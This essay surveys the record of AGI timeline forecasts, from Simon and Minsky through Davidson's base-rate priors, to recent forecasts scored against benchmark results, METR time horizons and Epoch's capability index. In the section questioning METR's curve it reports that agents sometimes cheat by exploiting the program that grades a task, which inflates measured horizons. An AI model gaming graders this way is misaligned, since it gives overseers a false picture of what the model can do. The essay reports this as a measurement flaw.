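Sceptics often cite failed AI forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s as a reason to dismiss short timelines today, although people misquote or misdate several of them. In the past few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on narrower questions.

### What the pioneers predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His more famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were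 nowhere near that capable by either date.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's forecast, because in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. But people can keep a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary to type. Simon was wrong about what machines would be technically able to do, whether or not people exaggerate his forecast.

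Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He expected researchers to have largely worked out how to build artificial intelligence by then. If a generation is thirty years, his forecast had proved wrong by 1997.

In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a still bolder forecast to Minsky, that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation should not count as a failed forecast, since nobody can establish that Minsky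 made it. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no remarks of this kind from before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed, but the 1965 forecast is the easiest to forgive because he attached a rough probability to it. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, he was allowing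 a 40% chance that he was wrong.

The roboticist Hans Moravec doesn't really belong on the list of failures. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038, a line Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out. Yudkowsky's dialogue says he predicted strong AI for 2010, but that date was for hardware. Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike processing power before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he later raised his estimate of the necessary computing power tenfold but kept 2030 for the personal computer because prices had fallen faster than he expected.

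Another early forecast is still open. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence and wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named years because AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising the same thing within thirty years. The intelligence he predicted could also come from enhanced human brains or close links between people and computers, so his forecast is not quite about AGI.

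Twenty-two of the 26 years in Vinge's window have passed. If he had originally given the window a 90% chance, spread evenly, with 5% for earlier dates and 5% for later ones, then after 22 years without the predicted event, the same forecast would put about 73% on the last four. That confidence comes entirely from the deadline he set in 1993 and uses no information about AI, which is a good reason not to treat an old forecast whose deadline hasn't passed as new evidence for 2030.

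Famous forecasts were also bolder than typical ones. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. He found that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. The 59% who expected success by 2022 were too optimistic, but few respondents shared Simon's timetable. Researchers also did not promise human-level AI in every decade after that. Muehlhauser found that the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts he examined contained only three of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

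Some sceptics of the time also claimed too much. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate between languages because translation requires intuition. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus largely correct in his 1965 argument that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his argument applied only to the programming techniques then in use. A sceptic can be right about current methods without knowing how long better ones will take to develop.

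### Ninety-five predictions

Individual quotations are easy to pick selectively, so *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had collected by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the year given a 50% probability or the midpoint of a range. He kept the date unchanged when a prediction was about something rather weaker or stronger than human-level AI, which added some noise.

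Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. Of these, 21 expert predictions (34%) and 13 amateur ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. The dates of 15 predictions had already passed, and those failed predictions had much the same pattern of waiting times as the rest. The data also did not support a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

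Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and amateurs chose similar waiting times. They concluded that experts had added nothing, but their data don't support a claim that broad, because the dates of 80 of the 95 predictions still lay in the future and nobody could yet say which were accurate.

The sample is also less varied than it looks. AI Impacts (2015) edited the database, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 forecasts in a later collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Michie's survey of 67 people appears to have been entered in the original database as one prediction. People who expect AI soon are probably more likely to join the field and to publish a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that the first tendency shifts forecasts by decades.

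The common joke that AGI has always been twenty years away describes a forecast that is not irrational in itself. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it did not yet exist, the median wait would be twenty years in 1956, in 1986 and today. But the many years without AGI count against the forecast, because someone who had used that rate since 1956 would have given only a 9% chance to reaching the end of 2026 without it. The rate was probably too high for most of the period, although a 9% chance is not small enough to rule it out.

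Armstrong and Sotala's more general argument is stronger than their data. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat the same task and quickly learn how they did, and AGI forecasters can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude appear to have done fourteen years later.

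### A base rate from seventy failed years

Suppose a forecaster knew only that people had been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule of succession uses those seventy years of failure to estimate the chance of success in the next year. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any attempts. After n failures and no successes, the probability density of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, so values near zero are the most likely. The average value of p is then 1/(n + 2), which is the estimated chance of success in the next year.

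With n = 70, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%. Each further year without AGI lowers the next year's chance slightly, so the chance of getting through three more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is therefore 3/74, or about 4%.

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

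Seventy years of failures have nearly removed the second problem. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI in the next three years is still 4.1%. But an unreasonably hopeful starting point still inflates the result. The calculation uses only the number of failures as evidence against AGI, although a forecaster knows before the first failure that an ambitious research project is unlikely to succeed in any given year.

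### Davidson's priors

Davidson's forecast is about computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He replaces Laplace's 50% with a "first-trial probability", a judgement about how likely the first year of work was to succeed. If that probability is 1/N, then in the version he prefers, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

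He chooses N by asking what AGI resembles. For example, he lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he also makes a more cautious estimate. The table shows several of his first-year probabilities and what his formula gives after seventy years without success.

| What AGI resembles | Chance in the first year | Chance from 2027 to 2029 |
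|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (Laplace) | 1 in 2 | 4.1% |
| A goal of a serious scientific field, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 2.5% |
| A technology that transforms work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 1.5% |
| A notable mathematical conjecture | 1 in 170 | 1.2% |
| A goal of a serious scientific field, cautious estimate | 1 in 300 | 0.8% |
| The same, lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |

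Davidson also counts trials by the inputs to AI research, since a calendar year with fifty researchers is not equivalent to one with fifty thousand. One version of his model counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years rises by 1%, and another counts percentage increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He expected both quantities to keep growing quickly, so these versions put more trials in the coming years than in most earlier ones. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. Combining a high first-trial probability with a starting date of 2000 raised them to 12%, 25% and 28%.

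He then averaged the versions, giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). Spread over 16 years, the 8% comes to about 0.5% a year.

Davidson's framework makes some very low forecasts hard to defend. In his model, the failures so far do not by themselves justify a probability below about 5% by 2036. A forecast that low comes mainly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Bouchard's forecast of significantly less than 0.1% by 2032 is below even the most pessimistic row of the table, which would give about 0.2% over the same seven years. The list of past failures cannot explain any of this difference, though Bouchard's strict definition of AGI could explain some of it.

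### How far to trust a base rate

One objection is that the choice of comparison decides the answer. The rows in the table differ by a factor of forty, and Davidson calls all his arguments for them fairly weak. The starting date can matter as much. If serious attempts at AGI began only in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, Laplace's rule counts 14 failures and gives a 17% chance over the next three years. But the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. With a more sensible first-year chance of 1 in 50, a 2012 start gives 4.5%, compared with 2.5% for a 1956 start.

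A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the framework, called the framework useless because AGI never had a clear first trial that anyone could assign a probability to. The objection describes research fairly, but Davidson replies that he doesn't need the trials to be real, only a reasonable spread of probability over how much time, labour or computing AGI might take. On this view the comparisons are still useful, because nearly all of them, including ones that favour quick success, give a chance of a few per cent or less that AGI will arrive in a three-year period.

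Davidson also leaves out how close current systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving, which many people would consider the best evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. As of late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low.

A forecaster should therefore start from a base rate and adjust it as evidence requires. To move from Laplace's 4% for the next three years to 30%, a forecaster needs evidence about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 as if it does not. Reaching 50% requires a ratio of about 24, and reaching 90% requires more than 200. Dropping to 1% requires evidence about four times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then as if it does. A forecaster who starts from one of Davidson's lower figures needs larger ratios to reach 30%, 50% or 90%.

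A ratio of ten is plausible. Suppose systems as capable as today's would almost certainly exist three years before AGI, but would have had only a one-in-ten chance of existing by 2026 if AGI were further away. Their existence alone would then give a ratio of ten. People disagree about the one-in-ten figure. Someone who expects current methods to stall can imagine decades with systems like these and no AGI, and would put the figure much higher.

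### Recent forecasts came too late

Forecasters' accuracy is better documented on questions that close within a few years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It also found that both had underestimated AI progress on MMLU, on the mathematics test MATH and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

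In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, checked more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives the forecasts and outcomes he reports. FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive-programming problems.

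| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
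| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist underestimated progress by more than he did. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP publication *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also calls the panel's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro low, and says later benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030. If Todd's figure of 53% refers to the same problems, AI had nearly reached that level five years early. The $90 billion revenue forecast is as Todd reports it.

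Todd's FrontierMath outcome for 2025 also agrees with the 40.7% in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. But that report found that forecasters in a different survey had done well. Their median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, even though the best score when the survey began was 2% (24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model). They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the outcome was 72.6%. Their worst miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. All the clear misses were still underestimates. But these forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, forecasting months later, expected by the end of 2026.

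Todd also checked forecasts for December 2026 in October, which biases his results toward finding them too low. Benchmark scores rarely fall, so he could already show that a forecast was too low, but not that one was too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may still prove too high. He has a stake in the result too, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But neither his timing nor his stake explains why a FrontierMath score came more than three years earlier than forecast.

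The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a closer forecast from LEAP's experts, who gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm it, Todd's forecast will receive a log penalty of about 2.7, which is larger than the penalty for giving a 90% chance to something that never happens. Marcus had called a similar prediction by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy".

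LEAP's broader forecasts are harder to score than its benchmark forecasts. One question asked panellists to predict how other people would judge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after publication because it had presented the answers to this question as ordinary probabilities. No benchmark will settle such a question, and LEAP's AGI question has a similar weakness because it depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI exists.

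### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18. A delay of up to a year is short, but it can triple the forecast time. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for longer forecasts, but if it did, something forecast for three years away would take three to nine years.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks prominent predictions, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk's miss is more serious, because even after his deadline people disagree about whether AI matches an ordinary person across most cognitive work. The one forecast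 marked correct was Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Five forecasts chosen for their prominence cannot show how reliable company leaders are, and the grade given to one of them is questionable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton may well have been wrong about what deep learning could do, but employment figures can't show that, because hospitals could keep hiring radiologists for years after software became better at reading scans.

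The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, more systematically. In an earlier grading, it estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

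This is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered wild in 2025, even allowing for its authors having graded their own forecast. But *AI 2027* makes its boldest prediction about a period still to come, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The scenario could be right about the two years before that acceleration and still be wrong about whether it happens.

### Why the two records differ

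Simon and Minsky expected general intelligence too soon, while LEAP's panellists underestimated how soon AI would reach certain benchmark scores. One reason for the difference is that the early forecasts people remember come from a few enthusiastic founders, whereas LEAP records the answers of everyone on a broad panel. Respondents to Michie's survey, the nearest thing to LEAP in 1972, were also too optimistic, but much less so than Simon.

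The forecasts also had different targets. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and once it becomes well known, companies can direct money and computing power at it. Progress of that sort mostly takes sustained effort, and the forecasters underestimated how quickly it would come. Todd says that his forecasts often fell midway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued. Simon and Minsky, by contrast, were forecasting something that needed ideas nobody had yet had.

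Many of the pioneers also believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but the programs that eventually won at chess could do almost nothing else. People could make a similar inference today from FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. These benchmarks test a much wider range of reasoning than chess does, and the same general-purpose models do well on both, but neither shows whether a system can manage a six-month project or learn a job from its colleagues.

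An estimate from Laplace's rule already accounts for the seventy years in which nobody built AGI, so failed early forecasts, such as Simon's for 1980, are not a reason to lower it further. Simon's mistake is evidence about how far to trust experts' intuitions, including those of experts who now say that AGI is decades away.

Recent errors weaken the long forecasts made by the same panels. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI came within three points of that score in about thirteen months, four to five times as fast as he expected. Dividing the wait until LEAP's conditional median of 2050 by the same factor would move AGI to 2031 or 2032, but this would make sense only if the panel's AGI forecast were wrong for the same reason and by the same factor.

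Forecasters' errors became smaller as the questions moved from tests to the economy. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was less than half the score AI had already reached a year before his target date. By comparison, most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks, and the outcome was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. A forecaster who wants to move LEAP's AGI date earlier because of its benchmark record has to explain why AGI, which covers every desk-based occupation, is more like FrontierMath than like the use of AI at work.

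## The argument from measured trends

The most common reason for giving AGI a high probability by 2030 is that AI has been improving steadily and may need only a few more years of the same. In outline:

1. AI capability has risen steadily on broad measures.
2. The inputs behind that rise, mainly computing power and research effort, will keep growing for several years.
3. The measures track the abilities that AGI requires.
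4. AGI is therefore plausible by about 2030.

Todd made this case in his March 2025 essay "Will we have AGI by 2030?". He named four sources of progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers), more computing time per question, and "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools over many steps. He expected all four to keep producing progress through 2028. The computing power companies used for training was growing about fourfold each year, and better algorithms were about tripling what the same amount of computing power could do. Together, these amounted to a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective" computing power.

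Todd did not think this made AGI certain. He gave roughly even odds to transformative AI by around 2030 and to a marked slowdown, said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day, and called any figure below 10% overconfident. He thought the best objection was that AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at the long, vague ones that fill most jobs, because nobody can check the results fast enough to train on them. His main reply was METR's chart of time horizons, so much of the argument depends on one kind of measurement.

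### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

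P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam reads its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, b is 1, and the curve predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks, 20% on 64-hour tasks and 9% on tasks that take a working month. It predicts 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

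A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI does not necessarily have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

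A simple model of errors shows why horizons might grow exponentially. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. If its developers halve the error rate, it has the same chance of getting through 138. Each halving doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

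Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) because single benchmarks were saturating, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. The index uses at least four scores per model, from more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using an S-shaped curve for how a model's expected score rises as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Epoch set the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

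According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In September 2026, Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra's score as 167.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A gain of fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and a gain of six points a year would mean a doubling every ten months. The 4.3-month figure is close to METR's own recent trend, but ECI and METR's horizon are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

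### Extrapolating from 16 hours

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task suite, on which horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which implies a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. Later estimates are mostly around four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

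Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The table starts from April 2026 and compares doubling times of four and seven months.

| Target and success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
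| Working month, 80% | 5.4 | 22 months (February 2028) | 38 months (June 2029) |
| Working year, 80% | 9.0 | 36 months (April 2029) | 63 months (July 2031) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings, or eight to fourteen months. If the curve keeps its present shape, requiring 99% adds 6.6 doublings, which is more than two years even at the faster pace. How much reliability matters depends on the work. A company that can easily check results could run ten attempts at a task and keep the best, but it could not do that with a year-long project whose failure becomes clear only in the eleventh month.

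None of these dates is a forecast of AGI, because nobody knows which horizon AGI requires. Even for an automated coder, a narrower milestone, Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They also noted strong disagreement about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially. One argument for faster growth is that a person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, so later doublings may demand fewer new skills. METR found no sign of faster-than-exponential growth in models released up to March 2025, whose horizons fit an exponential curve much better than a hyperbolic one. Although the three forecasters share a model, their medians for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, partly because of such disagreements.

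### How solid is the curve?

The extrapolation starts where METR's measurements become unreliable. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help, but it relies on estimates of how long people would take to do them.

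A bigger problem is that agents sometimes cheat, earning a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting the program that marks it. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the faster pace. The lower figure is the better guide to what an employer would get from the model, but it may understate the model's ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

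Other statistical problems matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that would move every date in the table by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured doubling time could be wrong as well.

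*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress below 30 minutes therefore looked faster than it was. This does not explain the recent pace, because the best models' horizons are well past 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour in METR's January table, and the best horizon doubled four times in the following 14 months.

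*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, raises a more general objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has units like that. Ten ECI points could be a large gain in one part of the scale and could be a small one in another, so a straight line on the chart can't show that capability is growing steadily. The objection is sound, but it weakens forecasts based on time horizons less than those based on the ECI. A forecaster can predict when AI will complete month-long tasks without claiming that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in intelligence. The objection applies again when the forecaster has to say how month-long tasks relate to AGI.

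### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can mark most of them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed how soon AI will replace knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading too. It compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

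The November update looked at this weakness directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves at a hard task through repeated attempts, an ability people depend on when they learn a job over months. The results suggest that AI struggles to improve this way.

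Naam estimates the size of the gap from data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting its data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap may come from how METR times its tasks. Naam says that a specialist may do a METR task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR pays. If the full factor of ten applied, the unexplained gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 to about three. But an employer compares AI with its own experienced staff, so the longer benchmark times still overstate how much of the staff's work AI can do.

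Defenders of the trend can reply that a 33-fold gap is only five doublings. If horizons at work also doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, though from very different starting points. But Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months of data from one company are too little to show whether the trend holds at work, particularly since researchers may have given the models harder tasks over that period. The data are still among the most relevant available, because they come from the kind of work that AGI forecasts are about.

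### Benchmarks that fill up

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, while the other lets the model keep it. In the higher-scoring run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. FrontierMath scores approached the maximum almost as quickly, although part of the rise came from corrections to the benchmark's problems. Epoch's audit raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

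Steady progress can produce jumps like these, which look like acceleration. On an S-shaped curve, a model's score barely moves while the benchmark is far too hard for it, rises quickly once the difficulty is about right, and levels off near the top. A forecaster who extends the early scores in a straight line will expect the benchmark to last for decades. Todd says he made a similar mistake when he didn't appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

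A benchmark on which models already score near the maximum also gives no information about later progress. Forecasters have to look at tests on which models can still improve, and Business Standard lists two. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. These tasks are closer to what AGI would have to do than games or mathematics problems are. Models could quickly reach the top of both benchmarks as well, and the argument would then be about the abilities they don't test.

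Epoch AI has tested for acceleration more formally, using four measures that include the ECI, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics index. Progress sped up on three of the four, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. We would expect this pattern if Todd's best objection is right. AI improves fastest where reinforcement learning has clear answers to reward, but AGI has to cover many jobs that lack such answers.

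### Will the inputs keep growing?

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his essays about AI and computing power. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies are losing the ability to expand reinforcement learning without using much more computing power overall. When this training takes up 1% of a model's computing budget, a company can multiply it by ten and increase the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. On this view, some of the fast growth since 2024 came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of the computing budget.

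Growth in spending may account for more of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, progress would slow again once spending stopped growing so fast.

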